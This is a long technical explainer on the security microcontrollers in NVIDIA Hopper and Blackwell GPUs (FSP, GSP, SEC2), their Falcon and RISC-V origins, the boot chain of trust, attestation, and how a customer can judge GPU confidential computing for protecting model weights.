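# The security processors in NVIDIA GPUs and how to judge the confidential computing that rests on them

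## What confidential computing asks of a GPU's security processors

Confidential computing means running a workload so that the owner of the machine cannot read or alter its code and data while they are in use. Encryption can protect files on a disk and messages on a network, but a processor has to work on unencrypted data, which whoever runs an ordinary server can read from its memory. NVIDIA brought confidential computing to graphics processors (GPUs) with its Hopper generation, whose data-centre chip is the H100, and kept it in the later Blackwell generation. On both, the protection depends on a few small processors inside the GPU, and NVIDIA publishes almost none of the code they run. These processors start before the rest of the chip, check the code it loads, agree on encryption keys with the customer's software and sign a report on the chip's condition.

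Suppose a company has trained a language model and wants to run it on a rented H100, but does not trust the machine's owner. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, has the model. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system for this situation, in which the providers must not be able to read the weights, the datasets or the contents of memory on their own hardware.

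Even if a server's owner is honest, an attacker who takes control of its hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines, can read everything in the memory of the ordinary virtual machines running on it. On 6 December 2026 NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, disclosed that an attacker had got in through a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver. Malicious code later turned up on some of the company's hypervisors, according to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026).

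### Where the CPU's protection ends

The company's first defence is a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed outside study of NVIDIA's system, explains that each CVM has its own short-lived key. An encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller applies that key to all data passing between the processor and the CVM's private memory. The weights can therefore arrive over the network encrypted, and the CVM can decrypt them without exposing them to the hypervisor.

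That boundary includes only the CPU and its private memory. Disks, network cards and GPUs connect through PCIe, the link between a server's processor and its devices, and the CVM treats them as potentially hostile. Such devices normally use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without the CPU's involvement, but the CPU blocks them from a CVM's private memory. This matters little for a disk, because the CVM can encrypt a file and copy it to a shared staging buffer, and the disk can store the ciphertext without decrypting it.

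A GPU needs a model's weights in plaintext in its own memory to compute with them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out that if only the CPU is protected, the weights are exposed once computation moves to the GPU.

GPU-CC, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode for GPUs, works only with a CVM and extends its protection to the GPU. The CVM puts encrypted weights in the staging buffer. The GPU fetches them, decrypts them and keeps them in a part of its memory that hardware firewalls block the host from accessing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same treatment for prompts, generated text and intermediate results. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its own memory, so the secrecy of the weights there depends on the firewalls and on the difficulty of getting inside the chip package.

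### Why the GPU needs a root of trust of its own

The host controls the PCIe link, which is the CVM's only connection to the GPU. A hypervisor could therefore imitate the GPU in software or present a real H100 with tampered firmware. Evidence about the CPU and the CVM cannot rule out either attack, so in *PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving properties of AI models to outsiders, the CVM does not trust the GPU until the GPU has supplied evidence of its configuration. The GPU must start safely, agree on keys and prove its state, using processors that the host cannot control.

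These processors are microcontrollers, small computers with their own core and memory that are each dedicated to a control task. In the developer-forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, an NVIDIA engineer names three on the H100: the FSP, the GSP and SEC2. They run firmware, which is software for a device's own small processors rather than for the host computer. Some of the firmware comes from the VBIOS, an image in flash memory on the GPU board that the board's owner can overwrite. The driver delivers more of it through system memory, which the host can alter. The GPU itself therefore has to check the code before running it.

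The check uses hashes and signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and changing a single letter gives a completely different hash. A digital signature shows who approved a file. NVIDIA signs a file with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that NVIDIA signed exactly that file.

An attacker could still sign altered firmware with a different private key and supply the matching public key. The chip therefore needs a record of which public key to trust, stored where nobody can rewrite it. Fuses serve this purpose. They are tiny elements in the silicon that the manufacturer burns once to fix a value for the life of the chip. The boot ROM, the first code a processor runs, reads the fuses and is also fixed in the silicon at manufacture.

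NVIDIA's *Understanding Security*, a manual for the company's vehicle computers, gives an example of how a chip checks its boot loader, the next program to run after the boot ROM. The fuses hold a SHA-256 hash of the device maker's public key. At power-on the boot ROM reads the public key from storage, hashes it and compares the result with the fuses. It uses the key to check the boot loader's signature only if the hashes match. A data-centre GPU also uses a hash, a public key and a signature, but follows a different routine. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver sends the FSP all three for the firmware that the FSP is to start. The FSP boots from ROM as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the host CPU, and has finished its own secure boot by the time the driver loads.

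Secure boot is the rule that a processor rejects code without a valid signature. Many PCs apply a version of it, which NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* describes. The machine compares each boot program with a list of forbidden certificates and hashes, then with a list of permitted ones, and treats any program on neither list as untrusted. When each program checks the next before handing over control, the programs form a chain of trust.

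Nothing checks the first component in the chain, which is called the root of trust. NIST's *roots of trust* glossary entry describes it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". NVIDIA names immutability and formal verification (a mathematical proof that code meets its specification) as the foundation for such a component. Immutability prevents an attacker from changing a boot ROM, but it also prevents NVIDIA from repairing one.

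### Agreeing on keys and proving the state

Once trustworthy firmware is running, the GPU and the driver inside the CVM have to agree on a shared key over a link that the host can watch. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In the textbook form, both sides know a large prime *p* and a number *g*. The driver picks a secret *a* and sends *g^a* mod *p*, and the GPU picks a secret *b* and sends *g^b* mod *p*. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get *g^(ab)* mod *p*. A host that only listens has no practical way to compute this value.

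A host that interferes is harder to stop, because it can carry out one key exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passes between them without either side detecting it. Preventing this requires tying the exchange to an identity that the host cannot forge, which takes a secret that never leaves the GPU.

A genuine GPU with a sound key may still be in an unsafe state. For example, old firmware with a known vulnerability still has a valid NVIDIA signature, so a signature check alone would accept it. Measured boot records a hash of what the chip loaded, which identifies the firmware version, but it doesn't check whether that version is safe. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* explains that a PC stores this record in registers of a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module.

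Attestation uses such records as evidence, which a device signs so that someone else can decide whether to trust it. In the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards document, an attester produces evidence, a verifier appraises it and a relying party acts on the result. One of its examples is a bank's system that refuses to transact with a computer not known to be in a good state. In confidential computing on a GPU, the GPU is the attester and the company is the relying party, which can withhold the key to its encrypted weights until the GPU's report passes the verifier's checks. Nertney and Mandakolathur place attestation after the key exchange and before any program may run on the GPU.

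Researchers tried to do without new hardware from the manufacturer. According to Gu and colleagues, SAGE used a protected area of an Intel CPU to establish trust in the GPU, while Honeycomb analysed GPU programs as they loaded. Graviton proposed changing the GPU's command processor, but had to evaluate the change by emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is closed. Changing the hardware and firmware is the most direct approach, but only NVIDIA can readily do that on its own GPUs. A customer who no longer trusts the host's owner therefore trusts NVIDIA instead, because its processors now do the checking.

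### The attacker that GPU-CC assumes

The threat model, the list of what an attacker can and cannot do, gives the attacker broad powers that the GPU must defend against. Gu and colleagues assume the attacker fully controls the host, including its boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and attached devices. The attacker also controls the PCIe traffic and the baseboard management controller, a separate small computer on the motherboard that technicians use to manage a server remotely. The attacker can also reflash the VBIOS, move a GPU from one CVM to another or pull it out of its slot.

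| What the attacker can do | What the GPU has to do about it |
|---|---|
| Run the host operating system and hypervisor | Close protected memory and most control registers to the host |
| Read, change or replay PCIe traffic | Encrypt and authenticate data, and reject repeated messages |
| Log in to the baseboard management controller | Limit that route to readings of the card's health |
| Reflash the VBIOS or install older firmware | Check signatures at boot and report what it loaded |
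| Detach the GPU or assign it to another CVM | Destroy the old keys and wipe memory before the next use |

Denial of service is out of scope. The owner can always cut the power or the network, and the host's legitimate jobs also give it ways to disrupt service. The host launches CVMs and assigns devices to them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) notes that on some Blackwell servers the host also runs the control software for the switches that connect the GPUs. Such an attack could interrupt the company's service but should not expose the weights.

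NVIDIA's white paper puts "basic" physical attacks in scope and excludes "sophisticated" ones. A basic attack might use an interposer, a device inserted into a PCIe or memory connection to record the data passing through. As an example of a sophisticated attack, Gu and colleagues describe opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, which they judge difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That is reassuring against a dishonest technician, but less so against a well-funded owner who has many H100s to practise on and a very valuable model to gain.

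A model too large for one H100 may need eight. In NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode for Hopper, traffic between GPUs over NVLink, their direct connection, is not encrypted, though Blackwell does encrypt it.

The weights may leak even if the GPU's processors do all this correctly, because the CVM holds the weights before the GPU does. The CVM also has full privileges to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks the CVM has undermined GPU-CC as well. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies of security flaws in the CPU technologies that protect CVMs, eight on SEV-SNP and four on TDX.

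### What an evaluator has to find out

Published designs that build on GPU-CC tend to take the GPU's honesty as given. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* lists among its assumptions that NVIDIA's attestation reports the true state of the device, and *PAL*M* assumes that the H100 hardware is trustworthy. That is reasonable for a paper about something else. A company deciding whether to send its weights has to examine the assumption, and it can break the job into six questions:

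1. Which processors does the customer have to trust? A fault in any one of them may be enough to defeat the rest.
2. What does each processor load, and what checks that code first?
3. What do the session keys protect, and what still crosses PCIe in the open?
4. What does an attestation report prove? A valid signature on a list of hashes identifies the firmware, which is some way short of showing that the firmware has no bugs.
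5. Which parts can an outsider read or test, and which rest on NVIDIA's word?
6. What can the customer do after a flaw comes to light? The answer depends heavily on whether the fault lies in firmware that NVIDIA can replace or in a boot ROM that it cannot. Krohn (2026), in *FACEB13D exploit*, reported defeating the signed boot code on a mining card from Ampere, the generation before Hopper.

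## Identifying the security processors, from Falcon to RISC-V

An NVIDIA chip typically contains 10 to 40 small control processors. Their jobs include video codecs, displays, cameras and power management, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), which summarizes a talk by NVIDIA vice president Frans Sijstermans. A GPU-CC customer depends most on a few of them, including the FSP, the GSP and SEC2.

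The security processors descend from Falcon, a microcontroller that NVIDIA designed for video decoding. NVIDIA later replaced the core but kept much of the interface around it, so driver code for recent GPUs still uses Falcon's name and its security modes.

### Falcon

envytools, a project that documents NVIDIA hardware by reverse engineering, traces the first Falcon to a GPU called G98, where it took over the control of video decoding from a core called Xtensa. The name stands for "fast logic controller". By July 2016 more than 15 kinds of hardware engine used it, according to slides that NVIDIA (2016) presented at a RISC-V workshop. hexkyz and SciresM (2021), in *Je Ne Sais Quoi*, count ten Falcon-based units in the Tegra X1, the NVIDIA chip in the Nintendo Switch games console. One handles JPEG images and another controls USB.

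A Falcon has separate small memories for instructions and data, both inside the unit. The host can write a program into the instruction memory one word at a time through control registers, or have the Falcon's DMA engine copy it from system memory. Nova, an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, uses the DMA method and copies in blocks of 256 bytes, according to its source file *Falcon microprocessor base support*. After power-on, the Falcon does nothing until the host loads a program and starts it at address 0.

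Falcon has its own instruction set with variable-length instructions, and NVIDIA redesigned the encoding for version 5 of the hardware. Standard tools can't turn Falcon machine code back into readable instructions, so the envytools developers wrote a disassembler for it.

Since the host chooses the program, an ordinary Falcon can't protect secrets from the host. That is a problem for copy protection, where the Falcon handles keys that the machine's owner is not supposed to see. Some Falcons therefore have an additional cryptographic unit. The one that hexkyz and SciresM studied in the Tegra X1 contains an AES-128 encryption engine, a random number generator and 64 secret values in fuses.

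A program can load one of these secrets into a register of the cryptographic unit. Permissions attached to the register determine whether the program may read the value, use it as a key or overwrite it. Some commands also copy the permissions to other registers. A program can therefore encrypt data with a secret it cannot read.

### Non-secure, light secure and heavy secure modes

A Falcon with a cryptographic unit has three security modes. Non-secure code has no special privileges. Light secure code has some privileges, mainly over external memory, and can start only with the help of heavy secure code. Heavy secure code needs a valid NVIDIA signature and has "access to pretty much everything on the chip", according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*.

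hexkyz and SciresM worked out how the Tegra X1 checks the heavy secure code that the host supplies:

1. The host loads an ordinary program and starts the Falcon in non-secure mode.
2. This loader copies the signed program into instruction memory and marks that part of the memory as secure.
3. It puts the program's 16-byte signature into a register of the cryptographic unit and records the program's address and size in another register.
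4. It jumps to an address inside the signed program.
5. The jump triggers a hidden exception, which switches the Falcon to a boot ROM. At the same moment the cryptographic unit blocks the host from both of the Falcon's memories.
6. The boot ROM checks the signature. If it is valid, the signed program starts in heavy secure mode.

Nobody has to trust the loader, because the signature check fails if the loader alters the program or the signature. Once the signed program is running, the host can't see what it does. The program has to end heavy secure mode itself, by clearing a register and jumping out of the marked memory. It can also arrive encrypted, and the boot ROM then decrypts it with a hardware secret, so having the firmware file isn't enough to read the code. None of this helps if the signed program or the hardware has a flaw, and hexkyz and SciresM later exploited the Tegra X1's Falcon.

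Another weakness of the Tegra X1 scheme is that its cryptographic unit supports only AES, which uses the same secret key to make and check signatures. The chip therefore has to hold a key that could forge them. Nova's source lists both AES and RSA-3K, a public-key method with 3,072-bit keys, as options for the Falcon boot ROM, but the driver uses only RSA. With RSA, the chip needs only NVIDIA's public key, so an attacker who read out the whole boot ROM still could not sign new firmware.

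On Ampere, a heavy secure program on one Falcon can check and start light secure programs on others. SEC2 checks and starts the GSP's resource manager this way, but SEC2 then needs a light secure program of its own, which the CPU is not allowed to load. The resource manager can't load it either, because it runs in light secure mode. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the GSP therefore interrupts its resource manager, runs a heavy secure program that loads SEC2's firmware, and then resumes the resource manager.

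The Linux sources conflict on non-secure mode. According to the kernel documentation, non-secure programs typically carry a signature too, and a Falcon in heavy secure mode has to load them. A comment in Nova's source defines non-secure mode as running unsigned code, which matches what hexkyz and SciresM found on the Tegra X1. An evaluator should assume that the host can run its own code on a Falcon in this mode unless NVIDIA states otherwise for the chip being evaluated.

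### Why NVIDIA chose RISC-V

By 2016 Falcon was too limited for the firmware NVIDIA wanted to run. It could address only a small amount of memory, had no data cache and could not support a full-featured operating system. NVIDIA wanted a core with more than twice Falcon's performance, 64-bit addresses and an extensible instruction set, in less than 0.1 square millimetres of silicon.

NVIDIA compared an improved Falcon with cores from Arm and Synopsys and with Rocket, an existing RISC-V design. RISC-V is an open instruction set, so anyone can build a processor for it without buying a licence. Even an improved Falcon would have been too slow. Arm's Cortex-A53 had 64-bit addresses, but it was too large and NVIDIA could not add instructions to it. Rocket met most of the requirements but lacked the fast local memory that Falcon had. NVIDIA decided to adopt the RISC-V instruction set and build its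 own core, NVRISCV.

The workshop slides from NVIDIA compare the two designs:

| | Falcon | NVRISCV |
|---|---|---|
| Data width | 32 bits | 64 bits |
| General-purpose registers | 16 | 32 |
| Data cache | None | Configurable |
| Memory protection | None | Memory protection unit |
| CoreMark benchmark, per MHz | 1.4 | About 2.5 |
| Core area in a 16 nm process | 0.03 mm² | 0.05–0.06 mm² |

Memory protection matters most for security because, without it, a bug in any part of a program can expose everything in that Falcon's memory. A memory protection unit lets the firmware block code from regions of memory it doesn't need. NVIDIA's slides list isolation between security and non-security applications among the benefits of adding the RISC-V core.

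Anyone can read the specification of the RISC-V instruction set and use a standard disassembler, but NVIDIA keeps the design of its own cores closed. It has also added more than 20 custom extensions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024*. NVIDIA submitted one of them, pointer masking, to the RISC-V standard, which now includes it.

RISC-V International estimates that NVIDIA shipped about 3 billion Falcons over ten years. Sijstermans had already given that figure in an earlier keynote, basing it on public data, according to a blog post from Cadence, which makes chip-design software.

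NVIDIA's total of RISC-V cores shipped passed 1 billion in 2024. *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (2025), the abstract of a talk by NVIDIA engineers at the hacker conference DEF CON, gives the same figure. At 10 to 40 cores per chip, a billion cores would fill 25 to 100 million chips. The total includes every kind of controller across NVIDIA's products, so it can't be used to work out how many security processors are in use.

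### Peregrine and the cores with two names

Peregrine is NVIDIA's name for the subsystem built around its RISC-V cores. It adds a DMA engine, security hardware and other peripherals. Chip designers choose a 32-bit or 64-bit core and the extensions they need. RISC-V International reports that more than 30 control applications use Peregrine with a single software stack. They share boot code, an operating system and a separation kernel, a small program that divides a processor into isolated partitions. NVIDIA can concentrate its testing on one body of code, but a flaw in the shared boot code could affect several processors on the same chip.

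In 2016, NVIDIA planned to add the RISC-V core beside the existing Falcon and keep the interface compatible, so that the rest of the chip would need little change. Nova's source still refers to a "dual falcon/riscv (Peregrine) controller" and has a setting for which core is active. The Linux kernel documentation instead describes a single core that can run both Falcon and RISC-V code. In either case, the driver deals with one controller that accepts both kinds of code.

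This is why the same processor can appear under different names. The Linux kernel documentation gives the GSP and SEC2 as examples of Falcons, in a description based on Ampere and earlier GPUs. Gu and colleagues call both RISC-V microcontrollers in their study of the H100. The change took more than one generation. According to Tom's Hardware, the GSP already had a RISC-V core in Turing, the generation before Ampere.

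### From protected video to GPU-CC

GPU-CC grew out of copy protection for films. To play a protected film, a GPU has to decrypt and decode it, which leaves decoded frames in memory where someone could copy them. NVIDIA put these frames in a video protected region. If an engine reads from this region and then tries to write outside it, the hardware raises a fault. Only a secured display engine is exempt, because it has to send the picture to a screen over HDMI or DisplayPort.

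The same rule can protect a company's model weights if data can leave the region only in encrypted form. NVIDIA's engineers realised that Ampere GPUs already had enough of the hardware for a partial version of this protection. New firmware could set up a protected region of GPU memory from which only SEC2 could copy data out, after encrypting it. Any other engine that tried would cause a fault.

NVIDIA called this Ampere Protected Memory, to avoid confusion with full confidential computing. It could keep data secret but not code, and it could not stop an attacker from altering either. Microsoft offered it as a preview to selected Azure customers in spring 2022. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), the slides of a joint NVIDIA and Microsoft talk, compares the preview with the H100. The preview used an ordinary virtual machine with a measured boot, whereas the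 H100 uses a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The A100 could also attest to its own state only in part.

The H100's hardware development was already at a late stage when NVIDIA's confidential computing engineers asked for the missing features. Its copy engines, which move data into and out of GPU memory, can encrypt and decrypt in hardware, so bulk data doesn't have to pass through SEC2. The firewalled part of GPU memory is called the compute protected region (CPR). The rule from video playback still applies, so a compute engine that has accessed the CPR causes a fault if it then tries to access memory outside it. NVIDIA released GPU-CC for early access in July 2023.

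SEC2's role also changed. On Ampere it encrypted everything that left the protected area. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found session keys for data travelling from the CPU to SEC2 but none for data travelling back. They report that SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it, though they could not find out why.

### What each processor does on Hopper and Blackwell

The table combines findings from Gu and colleagues, the Linux kernel documentation, and an NVIDIA engineer's replies in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*. It leaves out the two jobs on which the public accounts conflict.

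| Component | What it is | Role |
|---|---|---|
| FSP | RISC-V microcontroller on the GPU | Boots first on the chip, checks the GSP's first program and gives access to device settings |
| GSP | RISC-V microcontroller on the GPU | Runs the resource manager and agrees on session keys with the driver |
| SEC2 | RISC-V microcontroller on the GPU | Verifies and decrypts commands and data, and wipes memory that the driver frees |
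| Copy engines | Data-transfer hardware on the GPU | Encrypt data leaving the CPR, and decrypt and check data entering it |
| External root of trust | Separate Microchip CEC1736 chip on some boards | Controls the board's flash memory and checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP does |

The GSP has the widest access of these processors. On older GPUs, the host driver set individual control registers itself. Now it sends the GSP a higher-level request, and the GSP sets the registers. RISC-V International describes the GSP as having full access to everything in the GPU, including the memory. An attacker who took over the GSP's resource manager would therefore be in a very strong position, whatever the other processors did.

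The GSP's firmware has two parts. The FSP checks a small first-stage program, the GSP-FMC, which then loads the resource manager, GSP-RM. Gu and colleagues expand FMC as "First Mutable Code" and the Linux kernel documentation expands it as "Falcon Microcontroller", but both names refer to the same program.

SEC2 has less power over the chip than the GSP but accepts work from more software. Only NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver communicates with the GSP, while SEC2 and the copy engines also take work from the user-mode part of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running computations on GPUs. With GPU-CC on, all this software runs inside the CVM, so the host can't directly send commands to SEC2. A malicious program that got into the CVM could reach SEC2 more easily than the GSP.

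Two components could be called the root of trust. The Linux kernel documentation describes the FSP as the GPU's internal root of trust. The NVIDIA engineer considers the external chip more fundamental on boards that have one, because it starts first and loads the FSP's firmware. NVIDIA added the external chip to control updates to the flash memory. The chip can also report on itself and on the contents of the flash without going through the host's operating system.

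The FSP's boot ROM checks the same firmware again, so a faulty external chip alone should not let unsigned firmware onto the FSP. A customer who also wants the external chip's check has to ask the cloud provider whether its boards have the chip.

### Which processor signs the attestation report

Public accounts conflict over which processor signs attestation reports and which sets up GPU-CC mode, two of the most sensitive jobs on the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, the 2023 talk by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud assigned both jobs to the FSP. The slides, however, attribute wiping the memory and configuring the firewall to "GPU firmware", and they don't name the processor that signs. Their diagrams of the H100 label an FSP, a GSP and fuses for an identity key, but no SEC2.

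Gu and colleagues infer from NVIDIA's patents that SEC2 does both jobs. In their account, only SEC2 can access the device identity key, a secret that NVIDIA burns into each GPU's fuses during manufacture.

In reply to a question about Hopper, the engineer in the forum thread said that the GSP does the signing, with one partition for messages in SPDM, the protocol that the driver and GPU use to authenticate each other's messages and agree on keys, and a separate attestation partition that signs them.

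The H100's certificates also point to the GSP. Gu and colleagues extracted the certificates that a GPU presents to prove it is genuine, and they associate the device identity certificate with the GSP's boot ROM. The private key for that certificate signs the attestation key's certificate, and the attestation key signs the reports. The identity certificate's association with the GSP is hard to reconcile with a design in which only SEC2 can reach the identity key.

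On the H100, the GSP probably signs the reports. The certificates are the strongest evidence because they come from a GPU that NVIDIA sells. A patent covers designs that a company might build, often in deliberately broad terms. The forum reply is informal, but it concerns Hopper specifically and is consistent with the certificates.

It is less clear which processor sets up GPU-CC mode, partly because the job has several steps. The host or the baseboard management controller first stores the chosen mode in a memory chip on the GPU board, and the GPU adopts it at the next reset. The Linux kernel documentation lists confidential computing mode among the settings that software can read or change through the FSP, so the FSP probably handles the request. The patents suggest that SEC2 then creates the CPR and closes the firewalls, but Gu and colleagues could not observe these steps, which take place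 inside the chip.

Gu and colleagues argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, because the customer has to trust both. That is true for a customer deciding whether to use GPU-CC, but the location of the signing key matters once someone finds a flaw. A key in the GSP shares a processor with the resource manager and relies on the isolation between partitions to keep the two apart, while a key in SEC2 is in a processor that accepts work from user programs. A company reading a security bulletin about SEC2 needs to know whether the flaw could also let an attacker forge attestation reports.

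The answer for the H100 may not hold for later GPUs. NVIDIA moved the job of starting the GSP from SEC2 on Ampere to the FSP on Hopper. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver that SEC2 can do it again on Blackwell, although the Linux kernel documentation describes the FSP doing it on both Hopper and Blackwell. Someone evaluating Blackwell, or its successor Rubin, should look at that GPU's device identity certificate and ask NVIDIA which processor can use the matching private key.

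## Tracing the boot sequence from boot ROM to resource manager

The resource manager, GSP-RM, initialises and manages the GPU, but the driver delivers it through memory that the host can alter. A series of checks, starting from a boot ROM that nobody can change, therefore has to verify GSP-RM. On Ampere, the driver starts several signed programs on different processors to do this. On Hopper and Blackwell, it sends one message to the FSP, which starts the rest.

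### The Ampere sequence

Ampere lacks GPU-CC, but its boot sequence shows which jobs Hopper later moved to the FSP. The first program to run is FWSEC (Firmware Security), which is stored in the VBIOS and runs on the GSP in heavy secure mode. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, it starts after a reset, before the operating system loads the GPU driver.

FWSEC loads a device-initialisation program, devinit, onto the controller that manages the GPU's power. When devinit finishes, FWSEC scrubs the GPU's memory, which also prepares the memory's error correction. On consumer cards it scrubs only part of the memory at first and leaves the rest to a background task. The driver can't allocate the rest until that task finishes.

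Once the driver loads, it continues the sequence:

1. The driver finds FWSEC in the VBIOS and runs it on the GSP with a command called FRTS (Firmware Runtime Services). FWSEC sets aside a write-protected region of GPU memory, WPR2, for data that power management needs. From then on, only heavy secure code can access this region.
2. The driver loads a second heavy secure program, the Booter, from system memory into SEC2. SEC2's boot ROM checks the Booter's signature and starts it.
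3. The Booter checks GSP-RM, which also comes from the driver, and starts it on the GSP in light secure mode.

The driver controls when each program runs, but it can't sign programs or create the write-protected region. According to the Linux kernel documentation, only heavy secure code can create that region, so neither the host CPU nor the light secure GSP-RM can. If the host could create the region, it could also choose what went into it.

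This sequence uses two boot ROMs. The GSP's boot ROM must check FWSEC before SEC2's boot ROM checks the Booter. The kernel documentation's summary of the Ampere chain shows only SEC2's boot ROM. Courbot (2026), reviewing the summary on a kernel mailing list, asked whether its first line should name the GSP instead. Zhi Wang, who wrote the summary, replied that the line meant SEC2 and that, for brevity, the summary omitted the FRTS stage, which belongs just before the Booter.

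NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware* explains that the GSP's firmware files come with the driver, so updating the driver also replaces the resource manager, GSP-RM, which is not stored permanently on the GPU board. The same is true of Hopper and Blackwell.

### The Hopper and Blackwell sequence

Hopper's chain begins without the driver. The table lists each piece of code in the order in which it runs.

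| Code | Where it comes from | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| FSP boot ROM | The GPU's silicon | Nothing |
| FSP firmware | Flash memory on the GPU board | The external root of trust, if the board has one, and then the FSP boot ROM |
| GSP-FMC | The driver, through system memory | The FSP |
| GSP-RM | The driver, through system memory | GSP-FMC |
| SEC2 firmware | Probably the driver | Undocumented |

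The forum replies in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the* imply that the FSP's firmware is stored in flash, since the external root of trust both controls the flash and loads that firmware. SEC2's entry is inferred from slides by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, which list firmware for "security enclaves" among the code in the driver package.

The driver first has to confirm that the FSP is ready. In NVIDIA's (2026) code for Nova, the driver reads a status register every 10 milliseconds and times out after five seconds. According to a comment in the code, the wait should be instantaneous in practice because the FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power.

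The driver then puts GSP-FMC and GSP-RM in system memory. Gu and colleagues found that this memory is unprotected, so the host can write to it at any time. If the FSP checked GSP-FMC in that memory and then ran it from there, the host could swap the code after the check passed.

In the sequence that Gu and colleagues reconstruct, the FSP copies GSP-FMC before checking its signature. GSP-FMC then reads how much space the resource manager (GSP-RM) needs, allocates that much GPU memory, copies GSP-RM there and then checks it. If the firmware follows this order and the host can't reach the copies, replacing an original after it has been copied doesn't change what the GPU runs.

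Gu and colleagues say in their overview of the processors that the FSP checks GSP-RM, but in their step-by-step account of the boot they say GSP-FMC does. The second version is more likely to be right because it agrees with the Linux kernel documentation, and because the driver's message to the FSP contains a signature for GSP-FMC but none for GSP-RM.

The role of the GSP's own boot ROM is also unclear. Gu and colleagues link the device identity certificate to that boot ROM and say it starts before GSP-FMC. The kernel documentation leaves it out and goes directly from the FSP to GSP-FMC. The boot ROM may repeat the FSP's signature check or only start the program that the FSP has approved. If it repeats the check, a flaw in the FSP's check alone might not be enough to let an attacker run altered firmware.

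### Where SEC2 fits

According to the kernel documentation, SEC2 is not involved in the Hopper and Blackwell boot. The forum thread puts SEC2 last in the chain, after the GSP. Both accounts can be correct if the documentation covers only the steps needed to start GSP-RM and the GSP starts SEC2 afterwards.

A driver without GPU-CC may not need that last step. Skeggs (2025) lists confidential computing as unsupported in the patch that added Hopper to nouveau, an older open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs. The boot steps someone traces with nouveau may therefore differ from those of a GPU in GPU-CC mode.

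The SEC2 path that Gu and colleagues found in NVIDIA's driver, from Blackwell onwards, is harder to reconcile with Nova, which has no SEC2 option for Blackwell. The path works much like the FSP path, and they suggest that NVIDIA is moving early boot work to SEC2. In Nova, a patch by NVIDIA developer John Hubbard selects the boot path by GPU generation, using SEC2 for Turing, Ampere and Ada (the generation between Ampere and Blackwell for consumer cards) and the FSP for Hopper and Blackwell.

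Code for a SEC2 path doesn't prove that any Blackwell GPU on sale uses it. NVIDIA may have written it for particular models or for a later generation, and Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on an H100, which is a Hopper GPU. The evidence that Hopper uses the FSP path is strong. A customer renting Blackwell GPUs should ask which path the installed driver takes, because the path determines whether a SEC2 flaw could affect the resource manager before it starts.

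The names are inconsistent too. FMC is expanded as both "First Mutable Code" and "Falcon Microcontroller". "First Mutable Code" describes the program better, since GSP-FMC is the first replaceable code that the GSP runs. Hubbard's patch also expands FSP as "Firmware System Processor", while other NVIDIA sources use "Foundation Security Processor".

### The Chain of Trust message

The driver sends the FSP a request to start GSP-FMC in what NVIDIA calls a Chain of Trust message. Nova's source defines each field and its size.

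| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Version and length | 4 | Identify the message format |
| Address of GSP-FMC | 8 | Locates the program in system memory |
| FRTS region in system memory | 12 | Gives an address and size, for GPUs without memory of their own |
| FRTS region in GPU memory | 12 | Gives a position and size |
| SHA-384 hash | 48 | Helps to authenticate GSP-FMC |
| RSA-3K public key | 384 | Lets the FSP check the signature |
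| RSA-3K signature | 384 | Shows which private key signed GSP-FMC |
| Address of the boot arguments | 8 | Locates the GSP's start-up settings |

The fields total 860 bytes, and two four-byte headers bring the message to 868. The hash, key and signature take up 816 of those bytes. GSP-FMC itself isn't in the message, so the FSP has to fetch it from the address supplied.

The version is 1 for Hopper and 2 for Blackwell, according to a later patch by Hubbard (2026). During a code review, Hubbard (2025) confirmed that the signature size also differs between the two. Nova now reserves 384 bytes for the signature and fills any unused space with zeros.

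The FRTS fields replace the Ampere step in which the driver ran FWSEC to create the protected region. The driver now uses these fields to give the FSP the region's location, as an offset back from the end of GPU memory. The fields for system memory stay at zero on a GPU that has its own memory.

The hash, public key and signature come from the same file as GSP-FMC. NVIDIA's (2026) loading code checks that the hash is 48 bytes long and that neither the key nor the signature exceeds 384 bytes. It then copies all three into the message and leaves the signature check to the FSP.

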